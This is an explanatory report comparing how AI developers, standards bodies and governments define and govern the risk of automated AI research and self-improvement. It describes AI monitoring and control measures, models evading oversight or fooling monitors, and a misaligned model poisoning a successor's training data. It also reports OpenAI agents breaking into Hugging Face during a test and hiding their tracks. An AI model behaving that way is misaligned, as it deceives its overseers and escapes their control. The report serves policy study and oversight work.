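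At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has not written that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, already noted the gap. OpenAI also does not say whether its staff could still use the model for research on other models during a halt. This matters a great deal for self-improvement, because a finished model can speed up research without further development.

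An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. It is unclear who will prepare the evidence, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

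#### A precedent from cybersecurity

OpenAI has had to apply the unfinished Critical standard once. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity skills in Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and released the model two days later.

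To OpenAI's credit, it acted before it was certain and described the new safeguards publicly. But in version 2 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and no update appeared. It worked out the safeguards for one model while parts of that model's development continued. Doing the same for self-improvement would be riskier, because faster research would leave less time to write the rules.

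### The May 2026 critique

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argued that the Critical threshold comes too late, uses terms nobody can measure, and leaves OpenAI to judge itself.

The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the lagging indicator is triggered. This is slightly high, since the six months it assumes at five times the normal pace gives two and a half years, but the indicator would still be late. The post goes too far in also dismissing the leading indicator on the ground that a model better than the best human researchers leaves too little time to act. If OpenAI recognised such a model immediately and halted, most of those years of progress would never happen. They would happen only if OpenAI failed to recognise the model, or if many less brilliant agents produced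 the speed-up together.

OpenAI also has triggers that don't require a halt. It promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it calls for extra safeguards on models that it forecasts will become Critical.

The complaint about undefined terms is the strongest. OpenAI gives one example of a generation but doesn't define the term, explain how to tell whether two steps are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. Its own releases support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as a generation. It published the system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026 and the one for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. If that step was a generation, OpenAI was releasing generations at two and a half times the 2024 pace. If only the move from the GPT-5 series to GPT-6 counts, the pace was slower than in 2024. That step took at least nine months, since OpenAI's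 *GPT-5.2 System Card* dates from December 2025.

Even the best-measured trend is uncertain, according to the post. Epoch AI's estimate for efficiency gains in pre-training has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the post suggests that this much uncertainty could hide a fivefold speed-up. The interval alone would not, because it spans a factor of only about three. But OpenAI would have to compare two uncertain rates, one of them over only a few months, and many recent gains come from later stages of training that are harder to measure.

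OpenAI doesn't describe "a superhuman research-scientist agent" beyond those words, and the Astra card adds little detail. OpenAI lists separate tests for High and Critical in biology, but for self-improvement it mentions a cut-off for High on only one of five tests and links none of the five to Critical.

The post also objects to an "escape hatch", a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions do limit OpenAI, though it would decide whether it had met them. The clause is still firmer than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI's safeguards apply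 by default and a competitor's behaviour is only a reason for an exception.

The last complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI checks this category. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card describes outside tests of the model's biological and cyber skills and its tendency to underperform on purpose, but none of self-improvement. In the Astra card four months later, SecureBio tested biology and the security company Irregular tested hacking, but the self-improvement section contains only OpenAI's own tests. The framework permits this, since OpenAI promises independent testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible".

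In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessments could reveal whether automated researchers are behaving badly, but they do not check whether a model has reached High or Critical.

The post proposes replacing the threshold with a halt once a model's time horizon passes two months, as decided by an independent body. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The post acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check it and OpenAI could not redefine it under pressure. However, a time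 horizon measures what a model can do alone on test tasks, so it could pass two months without research speeding up, or stay below two months while thousands of agents accelerated research.

### The August 2026 statement on pacing

Version 2 mostly ties its safeguards to a model's release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, turned to the risks of developing and testing models internally, which the company said grow as models become more capable. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the early results on Astra as its reasons for the shift.

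OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold while the company used smaller-scale training and tests to study its models' behavior and check its safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

The new rules also cover everyday research. OpenAI now isolates any experiment that runs code written by a model, and it has designed its networks so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. Many experiments remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments, and safety research had priority for the move.

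Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship released in July. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

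These measures go well beyond what version 2 requires for a model that is High in self-improvement, and they apply where automated research would take place. But hacking ability prompted them, and none limits how much research OpenAI may hand over to its models or how fast that research may go.

OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI also wrote that month that safety should take priority if it could not meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth.

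## How does Google DeepMind define the risk, and how do the three definitions differ?

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reaches one when it has already substantially sped up AI progress, and the other when it could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind gives no figure for the speed-up. Under these definitions, a company could be past OpenAI's High threshold but short of Anthropic's, and it would be unclear whether it had reached Google DeepMind's.

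### The two levels in version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose severe risk unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, has two CCLs for machine learning R&D, the company's term for AI R&D. This version appears to still be in force, since the company's *frontier safety* page lists nothing newer.

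A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google DeepMind does not specify how much acceleration is substantial, which years the historical rates cover, or whether it means progress at Google or across the whole field.

A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that does its work for $11 million would presumably qualify, but one that costs $40 million presumably would not. Anthropic would accept the higher cost, since it allows a factor of five.

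"Any team" is ambiguous. It probably means every team, but it could also mean at least one, in which case a model that replaced a small group cleaning training data would meet the definition. The stricter reading fits better with the danger Google DeepMind describes at this level, which is that someone with enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful AI.

Google DeepMind can judge both levels partly by how much its own research has sped up, because it does not expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. When it tests for weapons skills, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

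### How the wording changed

In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) set the lower level at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab "if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The upper level was a model that could automate the whole R&D pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind classed both as misuse risks, because malicious actors who got hold of such a model could use it to develop powerful AI of their own.

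In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) changed the example to a doubling of AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate, and it counted any model that "can or has been used" for this. Full automation now only had to be cost-competitive with people using AI tools. For some months, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had nearly the same test for acceleration. Anthropic's October 2024 wording, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, "observed or projected".

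The two companies' definitions then diverged. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, dropped the word "can", the example of a doubling and the dates, and replaced the reference to the R&D pipeline with "any team". Version 3.1 keeps the wording of both levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. That description is hard to accept for the acceleration level, because version 2.0 at least gave readers a doubling to check claims against.

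Without the word "can", a model may also count later. If a company finishes a model in January that will double its rate of progress by June, the model could have counted in January under version 2.0, but under version 3.1 it counts only once progress has sped up. Google DeepMind partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below each CCL to catch models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but the company decides that the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable, it is allowed to respond by moving the alert threshold.

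### Why research and misalignment became one domain

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged version 3.0's separate sections on machine learning R&D and misalignment without giving an explicit reason. The closest thing to a reason is Flynn and colleagues' explanation, seven months earlier, for tightening the research levels. They wrote that models this capable might act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into the process of making and deploying AI, where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

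The merger also strengthened Google DeepMind's misalignment rules. In version 3.0 they were "illustrative only" and set no conditions for a model to meet before the company accepted the risk. Version 3.1 attaches such conditions to a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a risk of "significant" rather than "severe" harm.

The TCL for this domain covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn about its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra precautions, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal use. If that risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as automated monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also accept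 the risk without such safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

This gives the company a reason to act on a model that could evade its overseers but cannot yet speed up research. The threshold's wording is almost identical to that of the lower of two misalignment CCLs in version 3.0, so Google DeepMind has moved it from the severe category to the significant one. The higher CCL covered models that could undermine control even while people monitored their output, and Google DeepMind listed the remedy for it as "future work". Version 3.1 has no equivalent, so a model that did little for AI research would stay in the significant category even if it could fool its monitors.

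### Security and internal use

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level and level 4 for the automation level, on RAND's five-level scale, which Anthropic also uses. These are the highest recommendations in its framework. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

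Google DeepMind recommends a lower level of security for acceleration because it expects acceleration to come from many models built into the way a company works, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. A model that could replace whole research teams would be far more useful on its own, and the company thinks such a model needs "exceptional security" even if this slows innovation.

But the recommendations do not bind Google DeepMind. It can decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance because other developers apply the same security to similar models. It also says that the whole field must adopt level 4. All three companies thus leave themselves room to respond to careless competitors, and Google DeepMind's conditions are the loosest. It need only match a rival's protections, while OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival.

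Google DeepMind has tightened its rules for internal use. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only before the general release of a model at one of the research levels. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to "large scale" internal deployments. Version 3.1 instead applies it to "high-risk" internal deployments, meaning uses by Google's employees that could enable severe harm, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. This is an improvement, because a few researchers running an automated lab are more dangerous than thousands of employees summarising email.

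Google DeepMind commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but sets no such deadline for internal use. The acceleration level adds to this timing problem because a model reaches it only after speeding up research, so the rule cannot require a safety case before the model is first used for research. The automation level depends on what a model can do, so it could require a safety case before then if the company tested early enough.

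The deployment rules do not apply to "further development", for which the company requires only adequate security. In 2024 Google DeepMind promised to put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if safeguards were not ready. By February 2025 it wrote only that a response plan "may involve" a hold, and the two latest versions do not mention one.

### The case for outside checks

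The main outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, gives the personal view of a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It calls the new version "a meaningful improvement", mainly because the TCLs introduce safeguards before a risk becomes severe and because security against misuse is stronger. Its central criticism is that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information.

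The commentary also finds the governance section thin. Google DeepMind does not say who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The company disclosed more in version 2.0, which named three councils that might approve its response when a model set off an alert. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary calls the stealth TCL arguably the most important one to get right, yet "notably vague", because outsiders cannot tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

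The complaint about internal judgment applies especially to AI research. Outside specialists can test a model's knowledge of biology, but much of the evidence about acceleration is in Google's own records, and Google also decides what "substantially" means. External review is still possible. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of its automated research using extensive non-public data, although Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published.

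The commentary suggested that Google DeepMind publish overall risk assessments like Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) partly does this. It contains "holistic" assessments of the risks from machine learning R&D and from loss of control, and reports no significant "end-to-end" acceleration. That term suggests that the company looks for a speed-up of the whole research process, although the definition in version 3.1 does not use the term.

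### The three companies side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Replacement of all research staff, or the rate of AI progress | High: uplift per researcher. Critical: superhuman research ability, or the rate of progress | Acceleration level: the rate of progress. Automation level: replacement of research teams |
| Baseline | No fixed year; progress with little help from AI | 2024 | "Historical rates", no years given |
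| Speed-up required | 2 times | High: no figure. Critical: 5 times, for several months | "Substantial", no figure |
| Ahead or back | Both: progress observed or expected | High: current impact. Critical: one indicator ahead, one back | Acceleration: back. Automation: current ability |
| What must follow | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; outside review if the Risk Report is too heavily redacted | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until safeguards are specified | A safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment; adequate security |
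| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" |

OpenAI has the strictest consequence, a halt, but its Critical threshold also requires by far the largest speed-up. Google DeepMind's wording allows it to act on a much smaller speed-up, such as 30% or 50%, but doesn't require it to. Of the three, only Anthropic can declare its threshold for faster progress met based on a forecast. OpenAI's superhuman-agent criterion is also an early indicator, but it is met only once such an agent exists.

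### One company under all three definitions

AI could make a company's researchers twice as productive as they were in 2024, and its AI progress 1.5 times faster than before, without fully automating anyone's job. These figures are compatible, since in Anthropic's worked example overall progress becomes 1.5 times faster when algorithms improve twice as fast.

The company is below Anthropic's threshold. It has not replaced its staff, and progress itself, not just productivity, would have to double.

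The company probably meets OpenAI's threshold for High, which is defined as the equivalent of giving each researcher an engineering assistant. Such an assistant would seldom more than double a researcher's output, though OpenAI has not published a figure for the increase. The company is far from Critical, which would require it to produce in four weeks a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024. It would take about 13 weeks.

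The company does not meet Google DeepMind's automation level because people still do part of every job. A careful manager could decide that a 50% rise is substantial enough to meet the acceleration level, but one with a launch to protect could disagree. Under earlier versions, managers would have been more likely to decide that the level was not met, because the company falls short of both the doubling in version 2.0 and the threefold algorithmic speed-up in version 1.0, although Google DeepMind offered those figures only as examples.

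The next table shows what happens if progress speeds up further while everything else stays the same.

| Threshold | Progress 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster | 5 times faster for several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not met | Met, if AI is a plausible cause and the trend points to more acceleration | Met, on the same conditions |
| OpenAI High | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
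| OpenAI Critical | Not met | Not met | Met, if AI is the cause |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Unclear | Probably met | Met |
| Google DeepMind automation | Not met | Not met | Not met |

A forecast could change the first answer in the table. If the company, now at 1.5 times, expected its next models to double the rate of progress, it could meet Anthropic's threshold today. Zinner points out that Anthropic made its own forecast-based declaration in November 2026, one day after the date on a system card in which it put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, and that both statements can be true.

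## Why is it not among NIST's twelve generative AI risks, and has any government named it since?

NIST, the US standards institute, limited its Generative AI Profile to risks for which evidence already existed in 2024, which excluded most of the harms people fear from automated AI research. The category would probably qualify today, but NIST does not appear to have revised the list. The British prime minister named the risk in November 2026. California and New York have passed laws that cover parts of it without naming it.

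### The profile and its scope rule

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, to produce a generative AI companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released that January. NIST published the companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), in July 2024.

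It serves organisations in any sector that build, buy or use generative AI. NIST looked for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and consulted a public working group and outside commenters along the way. It settled on twelve:

1. Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. Confabulation (confident falsehoods)
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
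4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration (how people relate to and rely on AI systems)
8. Information integrity (including disinformation)
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration (data, models and software from other suppliers)

NIST says in the profile that it focused on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and set aside "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". The profile does not give automated AI research as an example of these, but in mid-2024 the category plainly belonged with the risks of future systems.

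NIST listed CBRN weapons as a risk even though it cites studies in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine, and it describes the danger as one that may arrive "in the future". But researchers had at least run those studies, while there was very little to cite on automated research. In May 2024, while NIST was collecting comments on its draft, METR was still advertising for engineers to work on a new project to test AI R&D abilities. Google DeepMind published its first thresholds for automated research that same month, and Anthropic did not add one until October, three months after the profile came out.

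The White House had already pointed NIST to a related risk in Executive Order 14110, which defined powerful "dual-use" models partly by three dangers. A model might carry out powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts make CBRN weapons, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The think tank IAPS (2024) quoted these dangers in its advice to NIST. NIST's list includes the first two but not the third. Its profile quotes the technical half of the order's definition but stops before the dangers. Someone at NIST must therefore have read the passage on evading control, so the gap is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

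### Other possible reasons

Two more explanations are plausible, though NIST gives neither.

The audience may be a partial explanation for the omission. A bank can test its chatbot for bias or train its staff not to trust every answer, but it has no say in how a developer trains its next model. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes the American Bankers Association, the health company Kaiser Permanente and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The working group also concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. Except perhaps for governance, these topics suit a product meant for customers better than a model that its developer uses in-house. The audience can't fully account for the omission, however, because NIST listed biological weapons, which a bank can't do much about either, and noted that risks can arise during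 design and development.

The other explanation is that automated research takes place inside a few companies, and in 2024 outsiders could see almost none of it. NIST describes a similar problem with training data, which developers mostly kept secret, and calls the science of measuring AI "generally immature". This explanation overlaps with the scope rule, since it is hard to gather evidence about a risk that outsiders can't observe.

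### What commenters asked for

NIST released its draft on April 29, 2024 and took comments until June 2 (Federal Register, 2024). It received about 80, including comments from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and METR. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears on the list of commenters.

Several groups asked for a category close to automated research. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) proposed six additions. One was loss of control, which they described as the risk that people may lose meaningful control over the "development and actions" of AI systems. The word "development" comes close to automated research, but they did not discuss AI systems that carry out AI development. The other five were labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, election interference, and collective failure, in which many organisations rely on the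 same flawed model.

The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing From NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI?* argued that no list of generative AI risks was complete without "takeover risk", the danger that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals. The group, which lobbied for binding AI safety laws, also wanted NIST to prepare for AI agents.

The closest request came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI asked for a category called misalignment and listed "covertly improving their capabilities" among the things misaligned systems might do. It also wanted developers of systems capable of large-scale harm to make an affirmative case for safety before continuing development, which would have covered internal work as well as release. But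 MIRI conceded that current systems lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that concession was enough to exclude the category under NIST's scope rule.

None of the three proposed automated AI research as a separate risk, and the final profile is further from the subject than the draft was. According to MIRI, the draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration, and Murray and colleagues found deceptive model capabilities in the same entry. The final definition of that risk contains neither. It covers people who trust AI too much or too little, treat it as human or become emotionally attached to it. The commenters had complained that the draft entry mixed unrelated problems and wanted the misplaced parts to have their own entries, but NIST removed those parts without adding the new entries.

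### Where the listed risks come close

NIST includes the confidentiality of model weights under information security, but it doesn't consider what a thief might build by using a stolen model for research. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a model's training data. NIST seems to have had human attackers in mind, but a misaligned model could also poison its successor's training data if the company had authorized it to write that data.

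The entry on human-AI configuration covers automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems, as when an engineer approves an agent's code after a quick glance. The remedy for automation bias is for people to be more careful, but that doesn't help much if agents produce more work than people have time to read or if a model is hiding its errors.

None of the twelve risks concerns the speed of AI progress, but AI that helps to make AI appears in two entries in the profile. The entry on the value chain, which mainly concerns components from other suppliers, mentions data not properly cleaned because of "increased automation from GAI". The entry on bias and homogenization describes "model collapse", in which a model trained on too much AI-generated data loses the rarer information that earlier models had learned. NIST's main worry about AI-made training data in 2024 was therefore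 that it would make the next model worse, whereas the developers' frameworks now deal with the possibility that the next model will be much better and will arrive before anyone is ready for it.

### Would it qualify now?

NIST wrote in 2024 that future revisions would add risks as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". That evidence now exists for at least part of the category. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). In November 2026, the company declared that its own threshold for automated research had been met.

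A high share of automated work shows how much AI is used, though, and a risk list needs evidence of possible harm. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it gives particular weight to risks already demonstrated "in similar contexts". OpenAI's agents provided such a demonstration in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. The agents were taking tests, not doing research, but a developer that automates its research gives agents similar access to code and computers.

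An entry on weakened oversight and sabotage in AI-run development would therefore meet NIST's rule, with stronger evidence than NIST had for CBRN weapons in 2024. An entry on an intelligence explosion would still fail the rule, because nobody has observed one. NIST could reasonably decide that sabotage belongs in a wider category, such as the misalignment entry that MIRI wanted. That entry would cover a model that corrupts its successor, but not dangers that don't require a misaligned model, such as a company that moves too fast to test what it builds.

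### After the executive order

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the profile. The profile survived because it was voluntary guidance that NIST had already finished. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the profile's parent framework. If NIST applied the same edits to the profile, they would affect the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. The plan did not ask NIST to add automated research.

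NIST does not seem to have updated either document since. An unsigned online guide, *NIST AI 600-1*, lists the profile as unchanged in early 2026, and its companion page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reports no draft of a revised framework by April. The guidance is voluntary, but the delay still matters because some state laws, including one in Texas, offer legal protection to companies that follow it. A company can follow all of NIST's guidance without considering what happens when its models do its research.

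The part of NIST best placed to take up the subject is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US systems from adversaries. Automated research could come up under at least two of these, tracking competition, because a country that automated its research first might pull ahead, and protecting US systems, because an adversary might steal an automated researcher. The list focuses on American advantage and security and does not include loss of control.

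CAISI launched a standards initiative for AI agents in February 2026, and NIST separately asked the public how to measure and improve the agents' security. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replied in March with *NIST RFI* (2026). It named AI R&D as a high-stakes setting alongside defence and critical infrastructure, and recommended work on the threats from agents that developers use internally, "and specifically from the automation of AI R&D pipelines". The 2024 comments had not asked for this. Apollo Research also wanted the field to work out what access and permissions such agents might receive, so that governments could prepare for particular ways of losing control. NIST has no obligation to act on these recommendations.

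### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike NIST's profile, it is binding. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

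Faster research is not on that list and would fit badly, because it happens over months and involves no single incident. Evading control is on the list, so a model that sabotaged its successor and escaped its developer's control could qualify if the potential damage were large enough. The definition would not cover a company that gained enormous power over everyone else by handing its research to perfectly obedient models.

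SB 53 comes closest to the subject in its rules on internal use, which is where automated research happens and which NIST's profile barely covers. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

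Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. If a company includes automated research in its framework for California, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework, it must do what it wrote, even though the legislature never mentioned the subject. This gives the state some control over the company's plans, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on the deception rule. The agents were in a test, but it was designed to measure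 hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether the exception for tests applies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, like California's SB 53, addresses possible results of automated AI research but does not name the research itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

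### The British call

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used the term "recursive self-improvement". He told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that people will always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warns of "systems that could build themselves without human control, known as Recursive Self Improvement", and says the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research.

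The warning rested partly on a letter from the directors of the UK AI Security Institute, dated the day before. As Faisal reports, the directors told Burnham that as AI development becomes more automated, there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. They also gave figures from the companies. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. In 2024, NIST said it lacked this sort of evidence for future systems, and now a government has used it to justify acting on the risk.

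Burnham proposed four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain wants the G20 to adopt these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency of the group in 2027. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

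So far the call places no duty on any developer. The guardrails set no threshold for automated research and no limit on how much of it a company may do. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the Institute. The one bill in the announcement concerns cyber security in essential services, data centres and IT providers. The Prime Minister's Office says the Institute will publish proposed international standards, which may give more detail, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. An agreement would also need the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company. The US federal government's list of risks still dates from 2024.

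## Why is it not among the EU's named systemic risks?

The EU named automated AI research as a systemic risk in the first draft of its Code of Practice in November 2024. A month later, the drafters moved it into a broader risk, loss of control, where it has stayed. Companies that follow the Code must therefore consider automated research as a possible cause of people losing control of AI, but they do not have to measure how much it speeds up AI progress or decide how much acceleration is too much.

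### The Act, the Code and the four risks

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, the company must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products and businesses that depend on it.

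Automated AI research easily meets the first condition, since only the most advanced models can do much of it. Whether it meets the second depends on what faster research leads to. The third is the hardest to meet because a model used only by its developer has no customers. But if that model passes a hidden flaw to its successor, the flaw could reach every product built on the successor.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, come close to naming the category. *Recital 110* lists risks that international approaches had already identified, including models "training other models" and, separately, problems of control. However, training is only one part of AI research, and the recital does not mention the pace of progress. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives problems controlling autonomous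 models as an example of systemic risk and adds that the most advanced models may pose "novel risks".

The final text of the Code of Practice came out on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Independent experts led the drafting for the Commission, and more than 1,400 stakeholders took part, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025). Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups.

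The part that matters here is the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. It specifies four risks that each of them must assess:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. Loss of control
3. Cyber offence
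4. Harmful manipulation

### How automated research lost its own entry

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks. One was the automated use of models for AI research and development, which the chairs warned "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and make it unpredictable. The draft listed loss of control separately. The list was provisional, and the chairs asked readers what should make a risk systemic and which risks to add.

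In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cut the list of systemic risks to five. The chairs renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and moved automated research into that entry, but kept a warning that such research could greatly accelerate AI development.

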